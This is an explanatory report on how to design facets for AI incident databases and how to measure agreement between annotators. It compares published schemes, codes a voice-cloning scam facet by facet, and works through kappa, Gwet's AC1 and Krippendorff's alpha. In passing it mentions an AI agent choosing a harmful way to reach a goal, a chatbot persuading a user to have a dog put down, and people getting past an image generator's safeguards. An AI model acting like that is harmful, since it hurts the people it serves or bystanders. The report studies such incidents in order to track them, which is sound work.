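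Hjørland's argument matters more when familiar categories no longer fit new incidents. For example, a facet for who acted, with the categories "human" and "AI", doesn't clearly cover an incident in which a person sets a goal and an AI agent chooses a harmful way to reach it. Combining existing categories in new ways doesn't solve this, so someone has to redraw them, which makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

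The two positions also suggest different ways of serving several audiences. The facet tradition favours one set of reusable lists, from which an insurer and a regulator can each pick the facets they need. Hjørland's view suggests that they may need different categories within the same facet, in which case picking facets wouldn't be enough. For example, an insurer might divide harms by who is liable to pay, and a regulator by the legal duty breached.

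It seems best to draft a scheme using the rules of division and to treat its categories as guesses about what will be useful. The designers can then try the categories on a varied sample of records and ask intended readers whether the results answer their questions. If annotators often choose "other" or repeatedly disagree over the same boundary, that would be a reason to re-examine the categories, although the cause could also be facts missing from the records.

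### Do faceted schemes produce higher agreement?

No study appears to show that annotators agree more often with a faceted scheme than with an enumerative one. The Cranfield experiments measured retrieval rather than agreement between annotators.

Enumerative schemes can reach fairly high consistency. *Library of Congress Classification Numbers* (Subrahmanyam) compared the numbers that 52 American library systems gave to 200 titles under the Library of Congress Classification, which is largely enumerative. The probability that a title had the same number across systems was above 85%. Books with several subjects were among those that varied, as expected when each book gets a single number. But American libraries often copy one another's catalogue records, so the figure probably overstates how often librarians working independently would agree. *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer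 consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) compared a list of index terms with two kinds of thesaurus, so it doesn't answer the question about facets either.

Facets probably help when the alternative is a single list that mixes characteristics, as with the detergents, but they also require annotators to make more decisions. If two annotators agree on each of five facets 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole record only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single list with 80% agreement would look more consistent, although it might record much less about each incident.

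A fair test would have two groups of annotators label the same records using the same distinctions, one group with separate facets and the other with compound classes. Researchers could then break the compound labels into their parts and compare agreement on each part. Higher agreement still wouldn't fully answer Hjørland, who cites William Cooper's 1969 warning that indexers can be consistently bad.

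## Which facets should an AI incident scheme contain?

Published schemes for AI incidents differ widely in their facets, mostly because their designers wanted to answer different questions.

### What the existing schemes record

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, built its AI Harm Taxonomy to identify and describe harm. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) look for four elements: an entity, a harm it experienced or might have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link from the system's behaviour to the harm. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi lacked that link, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. A formula that underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients doesn't qualify as AI harm either, because CSET doesn't count fixed formulas as AI.

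Annotators then label the harm as tangible or intangible. Other people can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. They generally can't observe intangible harm directly, and they often disagree about whether it happened. For example, a Scottish football club's AI camera once kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, while others might say it caused the referee emotional distress.

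CSET's annotators also record whether harm occurred. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, harm occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue, because the same fault could hurt someone later. Hoffmann and Frase use these levels only for tangible harm. The boundary was less clear for intangible harm, and news reports often lacked the detail needed to draw it.

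AIAAIC separates external harm (to individuals, society or the environment) from internal harm (such as financial or legal trouble). Its other fields include country, sector, technology and purpose. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared AIAAIC's fields with AIID's and found that neither database had a field for severity or cause. They didn't count the outside schemes that AIID hosts, which record some of this information for some incidents.

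One of those schemes, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) record what a system was for, how its makers built it and what went wrong inside it, and they mark each label "known" or "potential". The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser, with three facets that the AI Incident Database lists as entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other).

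Security specialists need more detail about attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes an incident separately from the vulnerability behind it, since one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. Its scheme records the stage of the system's life, the attacker's intent, the harm, and whether the attack affected confidentiality, integrity or availability. The standards body ETSI chose the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

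AIID's editors use four fields of their own: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. The OECD has a longer list, meant for governments and anyone else who reports an incident. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 criteria from four sources, including AIID and a register of product recalls. They kept a criterion if at least three of the sources used it or if it added something essential, which left 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the incident. The criteria about the AI model were cut from 15 to three, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

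| Scheme | Main facets | Main gap for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Type of harm, whether it occurred, harmed entity, link to the AI, sector, autonomy | No severity scale |
| GMF | System's goal, method, technical failure | No harm; weak evidence for causes |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent, timing | No harm |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One of 7 domains and 24 subdomains | No category for injury, financial loss or property damage |
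| OECD reporting framework | 29 criteria in eight groups | Depends on what the person reporting knows |
| AIAAIC | Sector, country, technology, purpose, issue, type of harm | No severity or cause |
| AI security incident taxonomy | Vulnerability, life-cycle stage, attacker's intent, harm | Leaves out the use of AI as a weapon, including voice-cloning scams |
| AIID entity fields | Developer, deployer, harmed party, system | No type or severity of harm |

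### A list that mixes harms, actors and causes

The MIT domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. A well-made list sorts incidents by one characteristic at a time, but this one uses at least three. Discrimination is a kind of harm, a malicious actor is a kind of person, and a system failure is a kind of cause. If someone gets past an image generator's weak safeguards and makes racist pictures of a colleague, the incident fits all three domains.

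People who work with the list also disagree about what it classifies. Sidhu and colleagues call it harm-oriented. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, says it covers types of risk and notes that it has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. Mylius, who built the tool behind an early version of the MIT tracker, therefore added severity ratings for ten types of harm, based on CSET's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses 13.

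The tracker's language models have to choose one domain for each incident. They would probably put the stopped voice-cloning payment under fraud and scams. In an earlier release, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 329 of its 426 malicious-actor incidents in that subdomain. The label is reasonable, but it doesn't record that the caller copied a relative's voice, that money was at stake, or that the bank stopped the payment. An annotator more concerned with the copied voice could choose privacy and security without misreading the incident.

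A priority rule, such as choosing "malicious actors" whenever somebody meant to do harm, could make annotators agree, but it would distort the other counts. Suppose 100 incidents a year violate someone's privacy, and attackers cause 20 of them in the first year and 60 in the second. Under the rule, the privacy count would fall from 80 to 40, even though the number of incidents that violated privacy stayed the same.

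The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests scoring the relevance of all seven domains instead of choosing one. This would preserve more information, but the scores would be hard to interpret. If the stopped payment scored 5 for malicious actors and 3 for privacy, the 3 could mean that the privacy harm was mild, that it was incidental to the fraud, or that the annotator was unsure. Separate facets for intent and harm would avoid the problem.

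The list works better for its original purpose, organising the risks described in many other documents. A reader looking for material on misuse can find it quickly under "malicious actors". Overlap between categories does little harm when people are browsing, but it becomes a problem when they compare category totals.

### Three tests for admitting a facet

Every facet takes annotators' time. At one minute per record, a new facet would take about 27 hours for the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents, and twice that with two annotators. A facet is probably worth the time if it passes three tests:

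1. Somebody can name a question that needs it.
2. Ordinary reports usually contain the evidence.
3. Annotators can apply it, so that two people reading the same report usually choose the same category.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) taxonomy policy sets similar requirements for whole taxonomies. Categories must be specific enough to apply to AIID's data, definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes, and the number of categories should be reasonable.

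The first test excludes facets that are merely interesting. It is stricter than the OECD's method, which favoured criteria that several existing frameworks already used. Frameworks can share a field because their designers copied it from each other, or because it's easy to fill in. The second test matters most for databases built from news stories, since a company's own investigators would have much more evidence. A designer can only guess whether a facet passes the third test before trying it on real records.

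### Who and what was involved

**Actor roles** pass the first test easily, because a regulator needs to know whether to approach the company that built a system or the one that used it. Reports usually identify at least the type of deployer, but they often omit the developer. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to infer a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic from an output's style or a product's popularity. When editors don't know a name, they can enter a role that the source supports, such as "scammers".

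If the sources don't support even a role, AIID's editors leave the name out. AIID is also removing old "Unknown" tags because they distort its totals. But a blank field can mean either that the sources don't identify the developer or that nobody checked. A separate value for "not stated in the sources" would let analysts report how often the developer is unidentified and still exclude those records from company rankings.

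The **system** facet helps engineers find failures in products like theirs. Reports name a general kind of system more often than a model or version. AIID records both when it can, for example "ChatGPT" and "chatbots". Categories for what a system does are likely to last longer than categories for how it works. Sidhu and colleagues point out that annotators using a list of methods drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

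### How it happened

**Life-cycle stage** is usually recorded as either pre-deployment or post-deployment. This barely distinguishes one record from another, because only 2% of incidents in the earlier MIT release were pre-deployment. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC, criticises this split as too simple and sorts 13 types of incident into four stages.

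More stages would help people who want to know where developers should intervene, but annotators would need more evidence to choose between them. "Stage" can mean when a fault arose or when it did harm. If a hiring tool learned a bias from its training data and later rejected qualified women, the fault arose before deployment and the harm came afterwards. Reporters usually know when the harm happened but seldom when the fault arose. CSET's annotators answer narrower questions, such as whether the event was a test, who ran it, and whether the conditions were controlled. A general scheme could record only whether the system was in a test or in real use.

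**Intent** passes the first test because a deliberate attack calls for different safeguards from an accident. Reports on scams usually make intent obvious. In other cases, annotators may not know whose intent to consider, or whether the act or the harm has to be intentional. For example, a city that installs facial recognition does so intentionally, but it may not intend for anyone to be wrongly arrested. In the earlier MIT release, models labelled 51% of incidents intentional but put only 35% under malicious actors, so at least 16% of all incidents were labelled intentional but put in other domains. Annotators could more easily judge whether the sources show that someone used or attacked the AI to cause harm. The categories could be yes, no and unclear.

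**Mechanism** is how the AI contributed to the harm. Atherton and McGregor suggest three overlapping lenses: misuse, failure and security. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) codes 499 incidents with 14 more specific failure modes, such as hallucination, malicious use and failed safety guardrails, and records every mode that applies.

Both lists include misuse, which repeats the intent facet. A mechanism facet could instead describe the AI's visible behaviour, such as impersonating someone, giving false information, making a wrong decision about a person, revealing private data, or moving a vehicle dangerously. Ordinary reports generally include these details, and annotators don't have to know why the system behaved that way.

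Evidence for the underlying technical cause is weak, as the GMF pilot shows. Pittaras and McGregor had experts with doctoral-level training in machine learning or AI safety label 41 incidents, about 12% of AIID at the time. The experts marked 48.68% of their labels "known" and 51.32% only "potential". These figures combine goals, methods and causes. Annotators nearly always know a system's goal, so the "known" share for causes alone was probably lower.

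In the paper, each incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. About 3.80 of these 7.41 labels were "potential". If the experts knew all the goals, roughly 61% of the 6.21 method and cause labels were "potential". If they also knew all the methods, practically every cause was "potential".

When a report on a translation error doesn't explain the cause, annotators form a hypothesis from earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and from what experts know about translation systems. This is sensible, but annotators who blamed biased training data for the first few translation errors become more likely to blame it for the next one. A chart of causes could then reflect their expectations more than what caused the incidents.

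Better-trained annotators wouldn't solve this, since the pilot already used experts. Technical cause therefore fails the second test for a facet applied to every record. It is still worth including for the minority of incidents that have an official investigation or a detailed company account.

### What harm, to whom, and how bad

Almost everyone who uses incident data needs **harm type**. Reports usually contain good evidence of injuries and financial losses, and weaker evidence of intangible harm. The facet has to allow several values because one incident can cause several kinds of harm. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, pushed thousands of families into debt and also involved unequal treatment of immigrants. Li and colleagues let annotators record up to two harms and told them to choose the most severe if there were more. This keeps the work manageable, but annotators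 then have to judge severity before they can record the type.

**Harm status** records whether a harm happened, nearly happened or could still happen. Annotators should code it separately for each harm, since one incident can include a completed privacy violation and a prevented theft. They also need an "unclear" value. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This assumption gives annotators a consistent answer, but a database that used it would count possible harm as actual harm.

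**Severity** passes the first test because a count that gives a scraped knee the same weight as a death is a poor guide to priorities. The second test is harder to pass because reports often give numbers of deaths, injuries or dollars, but seldom anything comparable for damaged trust or lost privacy. Mylius says the MIT tracker's five severity levels aren't meant to be equivalent across types of harm, so a 3 for financial loss and a 3 for privacy shouldn't be added or ranked together. It seems safer to record the quantities the sources give and have software convert them into grades. Annotators would then judge severity directly only where the sources give no quantities.

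The **affected party** facet helps show who lacks protection. In most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied, the people harmed weren't using the system. An earlier analysis they cite, of 639 reports on AI more broadly, found the opposite. If both are right, warnings to users would have prevented more of the older harms than of the newer ones. To check this, annotators need to record the party's relation to the system (user, other individual, community or society) as well as its name.

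AIID's field for harmed parties mixes groups of people, such as road users, with interests, such as "privacy" and "epistemic integrity" (people's ability to know what is true). Atherton and McGregor advise editors who list an interest to also name the affected people when they can. Privacy would fit better under harm type, with the person who lost it under affected party.

### How strong is the evidence?

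Anyone who uses a count may want to know how much of it depends on allegations. Several schemes record uncertainty. GMF uses the marks "known" and "potential", and annotators using CSET's scheme can answer "maybe" to the AI Incident Database form's question about the link between the AI and the harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes a rating of information quality and confidence for each incident.

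These ratings can mix up two kinds of doubt. An annotator may be unsure how the scheme applies to a clear report, or may understand an allegation but be unsure whether it's true. A facet for **strength of evidence** should cover only doubt about the facts. Atherton and McGregor already have editors word titles differently for allegations, admissions, official findings and disputed claims. Those four could serve as the facet's categories, and annotators could apply them fairly easily because it's usually clear from the source who is making a claim.

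Each important fact in a record should have its own rating, including at least the AI's involvement and each harm, because some facts may be confirmed when others are not. For example, a bank may confirm that it stopped a payment while nobody can confirm that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

### Legal categories

A facet for legal categories could help officials estimate how many incidents a law covers. The MIT tracker uses a language model to assign each incident one of four risk levels from the EU AI Act. In the earlier release, the model labeled 35% of incidents high-risk and 3% unacceptable, a level that would make those uses illegal. These labels are the model's readings of the law, not decisions by a court or regulator, and the models had more trouble with this facet than with any other in the MIT pilot.

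Annotators could record the facts of each incident and leave a lawyer to write a rule that uses them to identify incidents a law may cover. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the AI Act sets a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. A database with facets for harm type, status, severity and system could list the incidents that might fall under each deadline. The same approach works for California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

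Stored facts also remain usable when the law changes. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which Article 73 covers, so anyone using the label has to check which start date applies. After each amendment, a lawyer could rewrite the rule that assigns labels from the stored facts and date the result, whereas annotators would have to reread the records if the database stored only legal labels.

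Some legal conditions can't be reduced to facts in a news report. For example, it takes legal judgement to decide whether someone breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. For these conditions, the rule should return "possible" and leave the decision to someone qualified.

### Do lists of hazards fit records of harm?

Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of facets as an open problem. Hazard lists cover what might go wrong, so they can include disasters that have never happened and leave out common kinds of loss. For example, Mylius found that the MIT domain list had no category for deaths or lost money.

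MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, has a narrower list. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice. A request for help with a scam would fall under non-violent crimes, and so might the stopped payment. But a robotaxi that drives into a flooded road has no natural category, because the categories are suited to chatbot answers. The list also can't show whether anyone was hurt, because the benchmark measures only what a model writes.

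Existing lists can still be a good starting point. Li and colleagues combined two published lists of harms and revised them as they read their 499 incidents. They reorganised the privacy harms and found only one harm that the earlier literature lacked. Their final list has 41 harms in 12 categories. Their list of failure modes needed more work, because the main source dealt with engineering failures and many of the incidents came from how people used the technology. This is one study of one kind of AI, but it suggests that lists of harms transfer to incident records more easily than lists of causes.

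A list built only from incidents can miss slow harms, such as the loss of human creativity. Li and colleagues note that these rarely appear in databases of single events. Designers can use a hazard list to check for them. They can also add its categories as an extra label for comparing predicted risks with recorded incidents, as long as this label doesn't replace the facet for harm type.

### The stopped payment, facet by facet

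The scheme can give each harm its own entry, with a type, status, severity, affected party and evidence, to show who suffered which harm. The stopped payment then has one set of facts about the event and two harm entries.

| Facet | Value for the event |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Scammers |
| Developer | Not stated in the sources |
| System | Voice cloning technology |
| Test or real use | Real use |
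| Intent to harm | Yes |
| Mechanism | Impersonated a real person |
| Evidence that AI was involved | Allegation by the customer |

| Facet | First harm | Second harm |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Financial loss | Violation of privacy |
| Status | Nearly happened | Happened, if the voice was a clone |
| Severity | No loss; record the amount requested | Nothing to count |
| Affected party | The customer | The relative |
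| Relation to the system | Other individual | Other individual |
| Evidence | Admission or statement by the bank | Allegation by the customer |

Some of these values depend on details in the reports. AIID's editors use "voice cloning technology" only if a source establishes that the AI imitated a particular person. Otherwise they use the broader "synthetic voice/audio generation". The status of the first harm could also change under CSET's rules, which define a near miss as harm avoided through randomness, luck or "atypical intervention". A bank employee's routine check of suspicious transfers may not be atypical, so a CSET annotator could reasonably call the case an issue. AIID's definition requires only that the intervention come from outside the AI system.

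Annotators no longer have to choose among the four words that people might use for this call. "Misuse" follows from the intent facet, "near miss" from the status and "financial harm" from the type. "Fraud" doesn't need its own category, because analysts can find the case by searching for intentional impersonation with money at stake. That search will also return completed frauds, which they can separate by status. Neither the AI Act's clauses on health, infrastructure and property nor SB 53 would cover the stopped payment. The copied voice might raise a question of fundamental rights, so the AI Act rule would return "possible".

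### Several schemes or one common core?

AIID hosts several schemes on the assumption that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because those definitions determine what companies must report, but that several taxonomies can be useful side by side because they answer different questions. An engineer looking for technical failures needs different categories from a lawyer looking for discrimination. Separate schemes also let specialists revise their own lists without persuading everyone else.

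Agarwal and Nene want one standard set of fields so that analysts can combine records from different databases. Perset and colleagues add that countries should align their reporting early, because aligning it later would be costly and inefficient. Separate schemes also make it hard to study how facets relate if annotators apply each scheme to only part of the database. Suppose annotators label a random 12% of 1,600 records with one scheme and a random 30% with another. Only about 58 records would have both sets of labels, too few to say much about which technical failures lead to which harms.

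A single complete scheme would include fields that annotators often couldn't fill, and a field that is nearly always empty doesn't make databases more comparable. Agarwal and Nene propose 30 fields, including the application's version and the cause of the incident, which news reports often don't give. Bieringer and colleagues received early feedback that their security scheme was bureaucratic and required information that reporters didn't have.

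A small common core with optional modules is probably best. The core would contain the facets that pass the three tests, and annotators would fill it in for every record. Security researchers could add vulnerabilities, engineers could add technical causes where an investigation exists, and lawyers could add legal rules. Hoffmann and Frase designed CSET's framework similarly, with shared elements that each organisation defines and extends for its own purposes. But if every organisation defines "harm" for itself, the shared elements may have little in common beyond their names, so the core needs fixed definitions as well as fixed facets.

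The core can record whether an incident meets a disputed condition instead of excluding incidents that don't, which limits how far its writers impose their own idea of an AI incident on everyone else. CSET's annotators, for example, record whether each incident in AIID meets CSET's definition of AI harm, and the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show totals with and without the incidents that don't. Leaving those out reduces the number of incidents involving unequal treatment by race from 43 to 37, and the number in arts, entertainment and recreation from 35 to 19. Readers who disagree with CSET's definition can use the larger figures without anyone having to classify the incidents again.

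## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Designers check whether people apply a facet consistently by comparing the labels that two annotators independently give the same records. The right comparison depends on the facet. Annotators can give one incident several harm types, so their two sets of tags may partly overlap. Intent allows only one value per incident, so their labels either match or don't.

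### Comparing sets of tags

One annotator might give an incident three harm types: financial loss, loss of privacy and distress. Another might give it four: financial loss, loss of privacy, damage to reputation and unequal treatment. Together they use five distinct tags, two of which they share.

Librarians have measured the overlap between two annotators' tags since the 1960s, mostly with two formulas. In these formulas, *a* and *b* are the numbers of tags each annotator used, and *c* is the number of tags they both used.

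- **Hooper's measure** is c / (a + b − c), the shared tags divided by all the distinct tags. Here it is 2/5 = 0.40.
- **Rolling's measure** is 2c / (a + b), twice the shared tags divided by the sum of both lists. Here it is 4/7 = 0.57.

Rolling's measure gives a higher figure than Hooper's whenever the overlap is partial, so readers need to know which one a study used. They can convert a Hooper figure H into Rolling's with 2H / (1 + H). Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe Hooper's measure as the more common choice in library tests. Shams and Mercer (2012) point out in *Investigating Keyphrase Indexing with Text Denoising* that Hooper's measure is identical to the Jaccard index, and Rolling's to the Dice coefficient. A Hooper figure from a library can therefore be compared with a Jaccard figure from a study of AI incidents without conversion.

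Neither measure corrects for chance agreement, so the two figures may still reflect tasks of different difficulty. If one annotator picked three tags and another picked four at random from a list of ten harm types, they would score 0.23 on average by Hooper's measure. With the 1,436 subject terms in Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's vocabulary, they would score about 0.001. A score of 0.40 is therefore much further above chance with the long list.

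Studies also differ in what they count as a match. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva gave half a point when one indexer's term was a narrower version of the other's, such as "biomedical journals" and "scientific journals". In their worked example, the half point raises the two indexers' agreement score from 0.17 to 0.27.

With more than two annotators, analysts usually average Hooper's measure over every pair, which gives one unusual annotator a lot of influence. *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa* (Iivonen, 1993) gives an example in which four people index a book about labour disputes at a Finnish paper mill. Three of them average 31.1%, but the fourth shares no terms with the others and lowers the average to 15.6%. Yet one of the fourth indexer's terms, *työriidat*, means nearly the same as *työtaistelut*, which two of the others used.

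Both measures ignore the harm types that neither annotator chose. An analyst can instead treat every harm type as a yes-or-no question and count shared noes as agreement. With a list of ten types, the annotators in the first example agree that two are present and five are absent, which is 70% of the decisions. Adding 20 types that nobody would choose raises the figure to 90%, although the annotators' judgement is no better. Menzner and Leidner (2026) say in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the value of shared noes depends on whether the annotators considered every label, as engineers do with a checklist of aircraft defects.

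### Correcting single choices for chance

When annotators choose one category per record, **percent agreement** is the share of records for which they choose the same category. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because most records belong to one category. Annotators who barely read the reports would still agree on most records by choosing that category every time.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

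κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators used each category as often as they actually did, but assigned categories without regard to the content of the records.

The table compares two yes-or-no decisions about the same 100 incidents. About half the incidents involve financial loss, and only a few involve harm to an election. The annotators disagree about ten incidents on each decision.

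| | Financial loss | Harm to an election |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| Only annotator A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Rolling's measure for the "yes" labels | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Each annotator finds harm to an election in 7 of the 100 incidents. By chance, both would say yes to 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.5%, of the incidents and no to 0.93 × 0.93, or 86.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 87%, which leaves 13 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance. The annotators achieved three of those points.

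Statisticians call this fall in kappa the prevalence paradox, and it can be extreme. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items but had a kappa of 0.00, which happens when one rater gives every item the same score. For another attribute, they agreed on all 14 items, and the paper again reports 0.00. If all those scores were the same, kappa should have been reported as undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) also reports a kappa of zero where one annotator always gave the same rating, along with percent agreement and AC1.

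But the low kappa for election harms is useful to anyone counting them, because it reflects a disagreement that the 90% agreement figure obscures. The annotators agreed on only two of the 12 incidents that at least one of them put in the category. Helena Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), defend kappa on similar grounds, arguing that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the cases are nearly all alike.

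### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet assumes that annotators are certain about some records and guess the others as if by flipping a coin, so only the guesses can produce chance agreement. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" labels. It never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as a category becomes rarer. For election harms it is 0.13, which gives an AC1 of 0.89.

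Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of yes labels, is the probability that two independent annotators will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For the same percent agreement, it rises as a category becomes rarer, even though agreement is then easier to reach by chance. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of the cases and disagree as often as those rates allow. They still agree on 80% of the cases, which gives a kappa of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who labelled at random with a 20% chance of saying yes averaged an AC1 of about 0.53.

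AC1 also depends on categories that nobody uses, so a designer could raise it by adding useless ones. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators tag four sentences with 31 types of bias, 20 of which they never choose. AC1 is 0.90 with the full list and 0.65 with only the 11 types they used, while a coefficient similar to kappa is 0.23 with either list.

AC1 is best reported in addition to kappa. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, because researchers may otherwise pick the one that shows the highest agreement. Publishing the four counts for each category would be even better, because readers could then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

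### Ordered scales, several annotators and missing labels

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a severity scale, however, a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. **Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near matches. The quadratic version, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses for severity, squares the difference between the two ratings:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

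Suppose two annotators rate the severity of 30 incidents from 1 to 3, each uses every level ten times, and they disagree on six incidents. Percent agreement is 80% and ordinary kappa is 0.70, however large the disagreements are. Weighted kappa, which here squares the distance between ratings, is 0.85 if all six disagreements are one level apart and 0.40 if all six are between 1 and 3. Squaring the distance assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, which is doubtful if the top level means many deaths and the level below it means a few injuries.

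**Krippendorff's alpha** works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Like the version for unitizing, it is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In this example, three annotators choose between fraud and privacy, but don't all label every record.

| Record | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud |
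| 2 | Fraud | Fraud | Privacy |
| 3 | Privacy | Privacy | No label |
| 4 | Fraud | No label | No label |

The calculation excludes record 4 because it has only one label, so there is nothing to compare it with. Of the eight remaining labels, five are fraud and three are privacy. Annotators disagree only on record 2, where each fraud label differs from one of the two other labels and the privacy label differs from both. That gives ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 disagreements among eight labels, so Dₒ is 0.25. Two labels drawn at random from the eight would differ with a probability of (2 × 5 × 3) / (8 × 7), so Dₑ is 0.536. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.536 = 0.53.

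Fleiss' kappa can handle several annotators too, but unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it requires the same number of labels for every record. Alpha also lets analysts choose how to measure disagreement. If they use one minus Hooper's measure of the overlap between sets of tags, alpha corrects that overlap for chance.

### A separate figure for each category

A single agreement figure for a whole scheme can look acceptable even when annotators hardly agree on one of its categories. Combining the decisions on financial loss and election harm gives 90% observed agreement, 68% expected agreement and a kappa of 0.68. That kappa would be respectable by most standards, but for election harm alone it is only 0.23. Menzner and Leidner show that the combined kappa is an average in which each category is weighted by 2p(1 − p). Financial loss gets a weight of 0.50 and election harm only 0.13, so the categories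 with the lowest kappas may have the least influence on the combined figure.

Each facet and each category therefore needs its own agreement figure. For a facet with several categories, analysts can turn each category into a yes-or-no question and compare the annotators' answers. Rolling's measure is easy to interpret here because it gives the share of "yes" labels that the other annotator matched, which was 29% for election harm.

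### How many records does an agreement study need?

Agreement on a sample only estimates agreement on the whole database, so each figure needs a confidence interval. The table gives 95% intervals for the two decisions above at different sample sizes, assuming the proportions stay the same. The intervals come from standard large-sample formulas, which give only rough approximations for ten records.

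| Records labelled twice | Percent agreement of 90% | Kappa of 0.80 (financial loss) | Kappa of 0.23 (election harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 0.43 to 1.00 | Too few cases to estimate |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 0.63 to 0.97 | −0.23 to 0.69 |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.00 to 0.46 |

Annotating ten records can reveal a badly worded rule, but ten are too few to establish how well a facet works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which used ten incidents in its pilot, notes that changing the category of one incident shifts the pilot's exact-match score by 0.10. For election harms, there is about a 28% chance that neither annotator would use the category in ten records, which would leave kappa undefined.

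Agreement scores should be reported with a confidence interval, even when agreement is perfect. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and another annotator agreed on all 20 AI incidents they classified, but true agreement could still be as low as 83%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 from 31 service failures, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

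Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many records. The number needed also depends on how common the category is. Researchers would need about 80 records to show that a kappa of 0.80 is really above 0.67 if half of the records belonged to the category, but about 330 if 7% did, and only about 23 of those 330 would belong to it.

Researchers can deliberately oversample rare cases. The MIT pilot took one incident from each of its seven domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. Mengesha and colleagues drew separate random samples of full matches, partial matches and non-matches. Oversampling uses annotators' time well, but it changes how common each category is in the sample, which changes kappa. Analysts have to weight the records to match their shares of the database before they describe agreement across all of it.

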